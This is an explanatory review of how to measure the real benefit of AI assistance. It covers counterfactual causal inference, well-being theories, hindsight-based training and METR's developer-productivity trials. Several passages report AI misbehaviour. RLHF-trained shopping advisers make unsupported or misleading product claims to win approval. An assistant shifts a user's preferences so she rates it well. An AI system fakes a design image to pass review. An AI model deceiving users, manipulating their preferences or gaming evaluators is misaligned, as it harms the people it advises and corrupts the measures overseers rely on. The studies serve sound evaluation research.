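# Choosing valid measures of the realized benefit of AI assistance

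## What realized benefit means and what a good measure of it must do

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. Developers train these programs largely on immediate approval, which users give by rating an answer or choosing between two before anyone knows what will come of it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this practice assumes that what users prefer in the moment reliably predicts what will benefit them over time. Checking that assumption requires measuring benefit later, and it is not obvious which measure to use.

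Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to accept a job offer. The job pays more but is in another city, where her partner would have to look for work. The assistant recommends accepting and gives its reasons. She clicks the thumbs-up button and takes the job. This is an ordinary case. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that roughly 6 percent sought personal guidance. About a quarter of those concerned work and careers, including whether to take a job.

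Over the following months a researcher could record any of these:

- how well she does in the job, for instance in her first performance review;
- what an experienced career adviser thinks of the assistant's advice;
- whether she regrets the decision after six months;
- her score on a wellbeing questionnaire;
- how often she comes back to the assistant;
- her earnings, as the tax authority has them;
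- what the move did to her partner's work and happiness.

Each is an outcome measure, a quantity that researchers record after the assistance to estimate how much good it did. One can easily improve while another worsens. She may earn more but sleep badly, or thrive while her partner is out of work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that behavior, changes in use and reported outcomes can inform one another but are not interchangeable.

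### Compared with what?

Say that after six months she is happy in the job. The assistant may still have done nothing for her, because she might have accepted anyway after talking to a friend. Realized benefit is how much better or worse things turned out, by the standards of the people affected, than they would have without the assistance. Write Y₁ for a person's outcome with the assistance, Y₀ for the outcome without it, and V for the value of an outcome by those people's standards. Then

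realized benefit = average of [V(Y₁) − V(Y₀)]

over everyone in the group under study. A negative result means that the assistance did harm on average. Where an outcome touches several people, as this one touches the partner, V has to take in all of them, and someone has to decide how much weight each one gets.

Nobody can observe Y₀ for a woman who used the assistant, or Y₁ for one who did not. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one, and we can't observe the test score the child would have earned on the other program. More data of the same kind does not help. Anthropic has the transcripts of its users' conversations, but its researchers could not tell from them whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom people would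 have asked instead.

Comparing users with non-users can give a badly misleading estimate of an assistant's benefit. Suppose users later rate their lives at 7.0 out of 10 on average, and non-users at 6.2. If the users had better job offers to begin with and would have averaged 6.7 without the assistant, it benefited them by only 0.3 points, and the other 0.5 points of the gap would have existed anyway. Holland calls the raw gap the "prima facie causal effect". It equals the true average effect only under special conditions, and random assignment is the most dependable way to create them. Chance decides who gets the assistant, so the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. The average outcome in the group without the assistant then provides an estimate of what the other group would have averaged without it. This estimate is more precise when the groups are larger, but random assignment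 can't show what any one person's outcome would have been in the other group.

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people who were torn over a decision to settle it by tossing a virtual coin. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on whether to quit a job, and asked people about their happiness two and six months later. The coin acted as randomized advice, and people whose toss came up for change were about 25 percentage points more likely to report having made a change at two months. In a plain comparison, people who changed were happier than people who did not at both dates. The randomized estimate instead divides the difference in happiness between the two coin results by the difference in how many people changed. Across all questions, this estimate was close to zero at two months and 0.476 points on a ten-point scale at six. The plain comparison alone would therefore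 have suggested an early gain from changing that the coin tosses do not support.

The result holds for people undecided enough to let a coin sway them, and Levitt recruited most of them through media connected with his own Freakonomics books and podcast. The result is also an average, and Holland warns that when effects vary widely, an average may be irrelevant to a particular person. An assistant that helps some users overcome timidity and persuades others to leave a town they loved could show a mean benefit of zero. Researchers can partly check for such variation by estimating the effect separately in subgroups.

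Any effect also depends on what people without the assistance receive. The assistant may look valuable compared with no advice but worthless compared with a talk with a good friend. In the Anthropic sample, 22 percent of people mentioned having turned to other sources of support, so no support is often the wrong baseline. The baseline can also change during a study if people in the comparison group use a chatbot without telling the researchers.

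### Validity, reliability and the size of an effect

Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the thing it is meant to measure. Social scientists distinguish a concept, such as doing well in a job, from the instrument used to measure it, such as a supervisor's rating form. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) borrows seven tests of how well an instrument fits its concept. The simplest, face validity, means asking a colleague whether the instrument looks reasonable. More demanding tests check whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept and whether it predicts what the concept should predict.

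Whole studies can be valid or invalid too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates four ways a trial can go wrong. The outcome measure may not measure what it is meant to (construct validity). Something other than the assistant may have produced the difference (internal validity). The result may not carry over to other people, tasks or versions of the assistant (external validity). The data may be too sparse or noisy to support the conclusion (statistical conclusion validity). Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A trial gives what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question" if its randomization is flawless but its outcome measure is badly chosen.

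Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge applies it. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) checked reliability by giving some respondents the same survey twice, weeks or months apart. A measure can pass such a test and still lack validity. For example, two career advisers may agree perfectly that the assistant's answer is excellent because both admire its prose.

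Even a valid and reliable measure gives only an estimate, because a different sample of participants would have produced a somewhat different result. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true average effect. An estimated gain of 0.3 points with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 is compatible with both a respectable benefit and no benefit.

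To compare effects across different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The result is called a standardized effect size. Levitt's 0.476 points come to a little over one-fifth of the standard deviation in how much individuals' happiness changed over six months. Dividing by the standard deviation in happiness between people would give a different figure. Effects of equal standardized size also need not be equally valuable to a given person, for example a fifth of a standard deviation in salary and a fifth in happiness.

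The trial guidelines offer a template for putting all this into one sentence. With invented numbers, it might read: "Among adults weighing a job offer, access to the assistant raised life satisfaction by 0.3 points out of 10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), compared with access to a search engine, over six months." A claim that can't be written this way usually goes further than its evidence. Even a claim that fits the template should be treated with some caution, because the guidelines note that repeat studies in the social and behavioral sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals.

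### Five questions to ask of any measure

Every outcome measure captures only part of realized benefit, along with other things. Five questions help distinguish the two: what does the measure capture, what does it cost, how long does it take, can the assistant influence it directly, and whom does it leave out?

A measure can capture too little or the wrong thing. A performance review covers the woman's work but not her evenings. If the career adviser is asked to judge her decision only by what anyone could have known when she made it, the adviser is measuring decision quality. That is worth knowing, but it differs from how things turned out, because a sensible choice can end in a layoff. According to the trial guidelines, AI can also raise scores through fluency or length alone.

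Cost limits how many people a study can follow. Diaries and panels that question the same people repeatedly are hard to run at scale, as Denton and colleagues note, and later effects are hard to trace to any particular behavior of the assistant. Participants also drop out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six months.

It is hard to know how long to wait before measuring benefit, because early measurements can be too high or too low. In the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did better at arithmetic and reading comprehension while they had AI help, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that new tools can get inflated ratings because they are new, but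 it also describes a long-running study of one AI tool whose users found it more useful after they had got used to it. Researchers who cannot wait sometimes use a surrogate measure, an early and cheap substitute for the later measure, which is only useful to the extent that it predicts the later result.

The fourth question concerns assistant influence, meaning any effect the assistant has on a measure other than through realized benefit. A warm, confident answer can leave the woman feeling well advised, and she may still say so six months later even if her new job is no better than the one she left. Return visits are even easier to influence, since an assistant can invite them at the end of every conversation. Denton and colleagues compare this to social media recommendation systems. Platforms moved from counting clicks to tracking long-term retention, meaning whether users keep coming back,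 and the new metric often failed to address harms such as addiction, or made them worse. A tax record is much less open to this influence, because the assistant can hardly change the figure except by changing what she earns.

Finally, every measure leaves somebody out. Surveys miss people who do not reply, who may differ from those who do. Levitt could check for this because some participants had named a friend or relative who also answered questions. About 86 percent of participants completed the two-month survey when the friend or relative's account matched the coin's instruction, compared with about 80 percent when it did not. Retention figures don't show how life went for people who stopped using the assistant. The woman's own scores also leave out her partner, so a researcher would have to ask the partner separately.

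### Satisfied wishes, good feeling or objective goods

Even a perfect trial would not settle what V should contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the answers into three families, and each supports using different measures.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. The view favors measuring choices and progress toward goals she named in advance. In its crudest form, where only present desires count, a thumbs-up is nearly the ideal measure. Philosophers have mostly replaced that form with one that counts what she would want if she knew the facts. This version gives later regret more weight than early approval, because by then she knows how things turned out. Desire theories also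 have difficulty with self-perpetuating desires. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, with an unlimited free supply. Adding up satisfied cravings would make addiction look like a benefit, which is a reason to be wary of using daily visits to an assistant as a measure.

Hedonists hold that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. They would naturally measure benefit with wellbeing scales and repeated questions about mood, preferably over a long period, since, as *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) observes, painful stretches can contribute to happiness later on. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked, though nothing in them would be real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. The objection has practical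 force here because an assistant that soothed the woman every night might well improve her mood score while she stayed in a job that was wearing her down.

Objective list theories count certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, as good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Under these theories, expert judgment, tests of skill, and evidence about her relationships carry more weight, while tax-recorded earnings matter mainly as a means to other goods. Critics find it elitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither like it nor want it. Defining benefit by the standards of the people affected partly accepts this criticism, so a convinced objective-list theorist would reject that definition.

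How often these views disagree in practice is partly an empirical question. In one scenario, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Respondents answered one or both questions about which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. Across all the study's scenarios, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, so predicted happiness is a good guide to at least hypothetical choices. But people were consistently more likely to choose the option with more money than to expect it to make them happier. Agreement was lowest in scenarios designed to resemble important decisions in students' lives. Two researchers could therefore study the same woman after she was advised to take a better-paid job and reach opposite conclusions about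 the advice, without either making a mistake, because one measured whether she got what she wanted and the other measured how she felt.

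## Theory and simulation: when a later measure escapes the assistant's influence

Waiting six months before asking the woman about her new job gives her time to find out how it went, but her answer may still carry traces of the assistant's persuasion. A simple equation separates the parts of her answer:

M = aY + bI + error

M is the measure, for example her rating of the move on a ten-point scale. Y is how things actually turned out for her. I is the assistant's direct influence on her report, such as a lasting impression of having been well advised. The number a is how strongly M depends on Y, and b is how strongly M depends on I. The error term covers everything else that affects M, such as her mood that day.

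Suppose researchers give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of a large group. The average difference between the halves is then

gap in M = a × (gap in Y) + b × (gap in I)

Random assignment balances the error term between the two groups, apart from chance, but not the influence term, because only one group has the assistant that produces it. Let a and b both equal 1, and suppose the assistant makes outcomes 0.1 points worse but adds 0.3 points to what people report. The trial will show a gain of 0.2 points even though the assistant did harm. A larger trial would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

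Epidemiologists call this problem differential measurement error, meaning error that differs between the treated and the untreated. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows that when the size of the direct influence is known, researchers can correct for it by subtracting it from the observed effect and dividing by *a*. Here that gives (0.2 − 0.3)/1 = −0.1. Researchers rarely know the size of the influence, but they can calculate how large it would have to be to explain the whole observed effect, which in this example is 0.2 points.

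A similar calculation works for yes-or-no answers. Suppose 60 percent of people with the assistant and 40 percent of people without it say their decision turned out well, a ratio of 1.5. If the assistant's influence makes people at most 1.2 times as likely to say so, whether or not the decision turned out well, the true ratio is at least 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. VanderWeele and Li also find that a false result requires less of this error than of an unnoticed prior difference between the groups. To explain away a ratio of 1.1, a prior difference would need a ratio of 1.43 with both the treatment and the outcome, whereas direct influence on the report would need a ratio of only 1.1.

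Researchers can sometimes estimate the influence with a sham assistant, much as drug trials use a placebo. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) led some people to believe that an adaptive AI system was helping them solve word puzzles. Nobody had AI support, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, the belief raised people's expectations of their own performance, and those expectations stayed high after they had done the puzzles. Higher expectations were also associated with solving more puzzles, so a sham may affect the true outcome too.

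The effect does not always appear in people's later reports. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), falsely telling participants that a computer input device had AI support again raised their expectations, but it changed neither their performance nor their assessments afterwards, possibly because they knew such devices well. Both experiments tested little more than the label "AI". A long, sympathetic conversation about a job offer could have a much larger influence.

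### Foresight value and hindsight value

Influence becomes a bigger problem when developers train an assistant on the measure, because training rewards an increase in bI as much as an increase in aY. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formally explains how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on immediate approval.

The account divides time in two. Up to time k, the user talks with the assistant. After that she acts and lives with the results. Her utility is what she gets from then on:

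U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what she does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good that moment is according to them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight.

If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, none of this has happened yet, so she can rate only what she expects. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value, which is her expected utility given her current beliefs about the world. The hindsight value is her expected utility according to a world model, a program that predicts what will follow from each action. Both values depend on the conversation because it affects what she does next. The foresight value also depends on it because the conversation shapes her beliefs about the consequences.

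Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, which the cheapest set lacks. If the assistant tells her that the cheapest set has it, the foresight value rises because she expects a bargain, but the hindsight value falls because she will buy the wrong television. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for misleading her, but only if the assistant's words affect the score solely by changing what she does, not by changing anyone's judgment of what her action leads to.

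Liang and colleagues argue that this condition can hold even if the outcomes are simulated. A world model may be wrong about televisions, but developers can leave the conversation out of its input. Its mistakes will then be the same whatever the assistant told the shopper, so false claims can't earn the assistant more reward by making those mistakes more flattering. The mistakes can still distort training. If the world model overrates one brand, for example, training would reward the assistant for recommending it. But simulation avoids long waits, and nobody has to suffer from bad advice to produce training data.

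Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) had already described a more general version of the condition in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a process for learning goals "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment, and they show that an agent cannot steer such a process toward easier goals.

The theory also bears on how long to wait. If researchers stop observing after N steps, their estimate of the difference between two assistants can be wrong by at most

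γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 60 after 50 steps. A short follow-up is therefore enough for a television, but not for a move whose effects last for decades, when the later effects matter to the woman nearly as much as those in the first month.

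The main objection concerns θ, which this account treats as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewarded her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raised it more than encouraging better habits did. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She knows accurately what happened, but the assistant has changed the standard by which she judges it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that relying on the final self gives "carte blanche for influence incentives".

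Relying on a person's initial preferences is not safe either. In another of their examples, a man starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and a chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant may do almost nothing. One of the cautious options accepts a change only if the person would prefer it to having no assistant under every set of preferences she might come to have. Researchers could approximate this as a check on a measure by recording the woman's standards before she consults the assistant, then judging the outcome by both her old standards and her new ones. If the two judgments agree, the apparent benefit can't be due to a change in her standards.

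### Simulated shoppers, diners and students

To test their account, Liang and colleagues had one language model shop with advice from another. The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, judged the conversations and predicted the outcomes. Each shopper chose among three products in one of ten categories, such as televisions or refrigerators. Every product had a price and eight features. The adviser could see a list of the features, which left some unspecified, but the shopper had to ask about them.

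Each shopper had one absolute requirement, which let the researchers calculate utility exactly:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing;
- −1 if the purchase did not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest qualifying product divided by the price paid.

A shopper who paid $500 when a qualifying television was available for $400 would score 400/500 = 0.8.

Under immediate feedback, the judge compared two conversations without knowing how the purchases had turned out. Under partial hindsight, it first learned whether the chosen product met the requirement. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while utility fell below zero. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 and utility at −0.71, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only a purchase that fails the requirement scores below zero, so at least 71 percent of these shoppers must have bought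 something unsuitable. With partial hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together, to 0.41 and 0.18. Utility also reached 0.12 when the small adviser model predicted the outcomes itself, although its predictions were less accurate than the large model's. This supports the claim that a simulation can help without being very accurate.

The researchers built similar simulations for restaurants and online courses. Diners wanted things like fresh fish or vegan dishes, and students wanted a certificate or a mentor. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction at the end of the conversation and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

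*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by several of the same researchers, varied the information the adviser had about the cheapest product. When information about a desired feature was missing, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases before training on immediate feedback and 84.5 percent after. When the adviser had information that the feature was absent, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that training made its claims less faithful to those beliefs without making the beliefs much less accurate.

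The same study also estimated how much utility shoppers lost when the adviser paltered, meaning it misled them with statements that were literally true. The loss was 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, larger than the loss from unsupported claims. This harm would show up in a measure based on what people bought, but not in one that only checked whether the adviser's statements were accurate.

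Partial hindsight also has a gap, which *RLHS* illustrates with a dishwasher purchase. The shopper required adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the adviser mentioned only the $950 one, and the shopper bought it. Under the formula, this purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81. Partial hindsight confirms that the racks adjust but doesn't reveal the cheaper model, so the adviser isn't penalized for omitting it. A person's later report has the same limitation, because she knows what happened to her but may never learn that she had a better option.

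### The same shops with human customers

Simulated shoppers might not react as people do. In a preliminary check, groups of 30 people compared the advisers in ten scenarios. The simulated judge's assessments matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched the participants' 95 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to an adviser trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret, a simpler measure than the questionnaires that other studies use.

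| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same in the two groups, although utility differed by 0.59 points. In terms of the equation, the first adviser's influence on the ratings offset its worse outcomes. Once people knew how their purchases had turned out, they gave higher ratings to the adviser that had served its users better. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the adviser trained on hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, so a developer who validated a rating scale on one version of an assistant could be wrong to rely on it for the next.

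The study shows that hindsight can correct a rating when the outcome is simple and soon visible. Half of the participants finished in under five minutes, so memories had no time to fade and preferences had little time to change. Utility was known only because the experimenters had defined it. Their formula makes an unsuitable purchase exactly as bad as the best purchase is good, and no such formula exists for a job in another city. The study compared two advisers and had no group without one, so it did not measure realized benefit itself. Both advisers were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and their extra training covered only a narrow task. The results show that immediate feedback can make satisfaction and utility diverge, but not by how much in the much larger assistants that people use now.

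### Which later measures are most open to influence

Medical researchers have long had to judge which outcomes a treatment can distort without changing anyone's health. According to the handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, when the person assessing an outcome knows who received the treatment, this knowledge can affect patients' own reports and any assessment that involves judgment. It is usually unlikely to affect a death count or the result of an automated test.

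The evidence on the size of these distortions is mixed. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding, or concealing who received the treatment. In the studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trials, knowing who had been treated moved the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, about 14 percent in the treatment's favor. An earlier review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, found exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes but a negligible difference in studies that mixed subjective and objective ones. However, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found no clear difference between types of outcome and concluded that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable.

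The following ranking, from least to most open to an assistant's direct influence, therefore rests mainly on how each measure works:

1. **Administrative records.** An institution such as a tax authority collects these for its own purposes, so the assistant can rarely distort them unless it helps to write them.
2. **Task success.** A fixed scoring rule leaves no room for a good impression. But if the assistant is available during the test, the score may reflect its ability rather than what the user gained.
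3. **Reports from other people affected.** The woman's partner did not talk with the assistant, but he may have heard her repeat its arguments.
4. **Expert judgment.** Experts who read the assistant's answer are exposed to its fluency, even if they don't know who wrote it. They are less exposed if they see only the decision and the facts behind it.
5. **Wellbeing scales.** The woman answers these herself, but the questions are about her life rather than the advice. Regular comforting conversations could still raise her answers or change her idea of a good life.
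6. **Retrospective reports.** Asking whether she regrets following the advice means asking her to judge the very thing that persuaded her. She also has to imagine the alternative, and her picture of it may come from the assistant.
7. **Retention.** An assistant can directly encourage people to return, and they may do so out of habit without being any better off.

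## Controlled experiments that score task success

In an experiment on task success, researchers give people a goal, randomly choose who may use the assistant, and score what they achieve by a fixed rule, so nobody has to judge how helpful the assistant was. Researchers mostly use one of four kinds of rule, each of which leaves something out.

To write an answer key, experts decide beforehand which responses count as correct. Anyone can then apply the key and get the same score. But a sensible answer that the experts did not think of gets no credit, and unless researchers weight the errors, a harmless mistake lowers the score as much as a dangerous one.

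In programming, researchers often use automatic tests, which run the finished program and check what it does. These are quick and cheap, but a program can pass them all and still be badly documented or hard for the next person to change.

Time to completion is easy to understand and to convert into money. It is a fair measure of benefit only if the finished work is equally good with and without the assistant. It also does not account for effort, and people benefit when a task becomes less tiring even if it takes just as long.

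Money earned reflects the judgment of someone who wanted the work enough to pay for it. However, prices also reflect bargaining and competition, and a client may pay before discovering a flaw. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a similar approach, though it covers AI systems working alone. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the finished work. The researchers also built an automated judge and tuned it so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted far too much of their work. One AI system had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a design. A fixed rule therefore protects against misleadingly good impressions only if whoever applies it can recognize them.

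### METR's trial of early 2025

Early experiments gave every programmer the same exercise. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one from 2022 with 95 freelancers, some of whom had the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 96 Google engineers in which AI reduced the time spent on a set task by about 21 percent, although the confidence interval was wide.

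METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the effect of AI on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

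Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, submitted each change for review by another developer, and reported how long they had worked on it, including any revisions. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers estimated

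change in time = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

On average, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI before any adjustment, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. After adjusting for difficulty, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

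The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the measured times, which they reported themselves (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. Someone who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Any survey that asks people how much faster or more valuable AI has made their work, as METR (2026) did with technical workers, should therefore be read with caution.

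The measured effect also depended on the choice of score. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes, and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. An assistant can raise all of these counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, the ten developers in METR's trial who completed tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when it was allowed. A researcher who scored the trial by lines of code would have reported a productivity gain.

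Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings in detail to find out how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why many kept using Cursor, but the evidence on this was unclear.

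The result applies to people who knew their code extremely well and used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues said that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might also do so in the setting they studied.

### Why the follow-up could not give a clear answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents, AI programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. METR (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

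With AI allowed, the returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took an estimated 4 percent less (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with them and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

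The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them than before declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

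Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on five of them and 80 percent on the other five, so the average saving is 45 percent. If she submits only the first five, the trial will find a saving of 10 percent. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent her work. METR believes its estimates are probably too low because of this kind of selection.

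Other problems affected the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Time was also hard to measure, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and it isn't obvious how to divide that time between the two. Some developers also said that the work they finished with AI differed in quality from the work they finished without it, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

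*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the published data. It estimated that AI saved 6 percent of time overall, 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were ones where AI would have helped most. No reanalysis can recover tasks that developers did not submit, so TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains. This gave a saving of about 20 percent, but TFD chose the assumptions to produce a high figure and did not offer it as a best guess.

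METR has considered several remedies. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would increase refusals and make the estimates less precise. Giving all developers the same task would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the task would be less like their normal work.

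METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, so the pilot measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of having AI assistance at all.

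### Time saved on work that people would not have done

Some developers in the follow-up told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents. This change, which economists call substitution, complicates any claim about time saved, even when every measurement is accurate.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Documents and code changes each take an hour, and she produces four of each. An assistant then halves the time for a code change, and she switches to four documents and eight changes. There are three ways to calculate her gain:

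- Her old work took 8 hours and would now take 4 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 6 hours, a gain of 8/6 − 1, or 33 percent.
- Her new work takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without the assistant, a gain of 12/8 − 1, or 50 percent.
- If the value of her day's work is √(documents × code changes), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41 percent.

The gap between the measures widens as the assistant improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent measured on the old work, 200 percent measured on the new work and 124 percent measured in value.

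In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Her gain in value always lies between the gain on old work and the gain on new work. It is at least as large as the gain on old work, because she could repeat that work with the assistant and use the time saved to do more. It is no larger than the gain on new work, because without the assistant she would produce the same value with a different mix of tasks that took less time.

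This reasoning assumes that people know how much the assistant speeds up each task. METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. If people shift toward tasks where they wrongly believe the assistant saves them time, the order of the three figures can reverse.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. AI may have saved them days compared with doing this by hand, but nobody would have done it without AI.

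The research organization Epoch AI ran into the same problem when it studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

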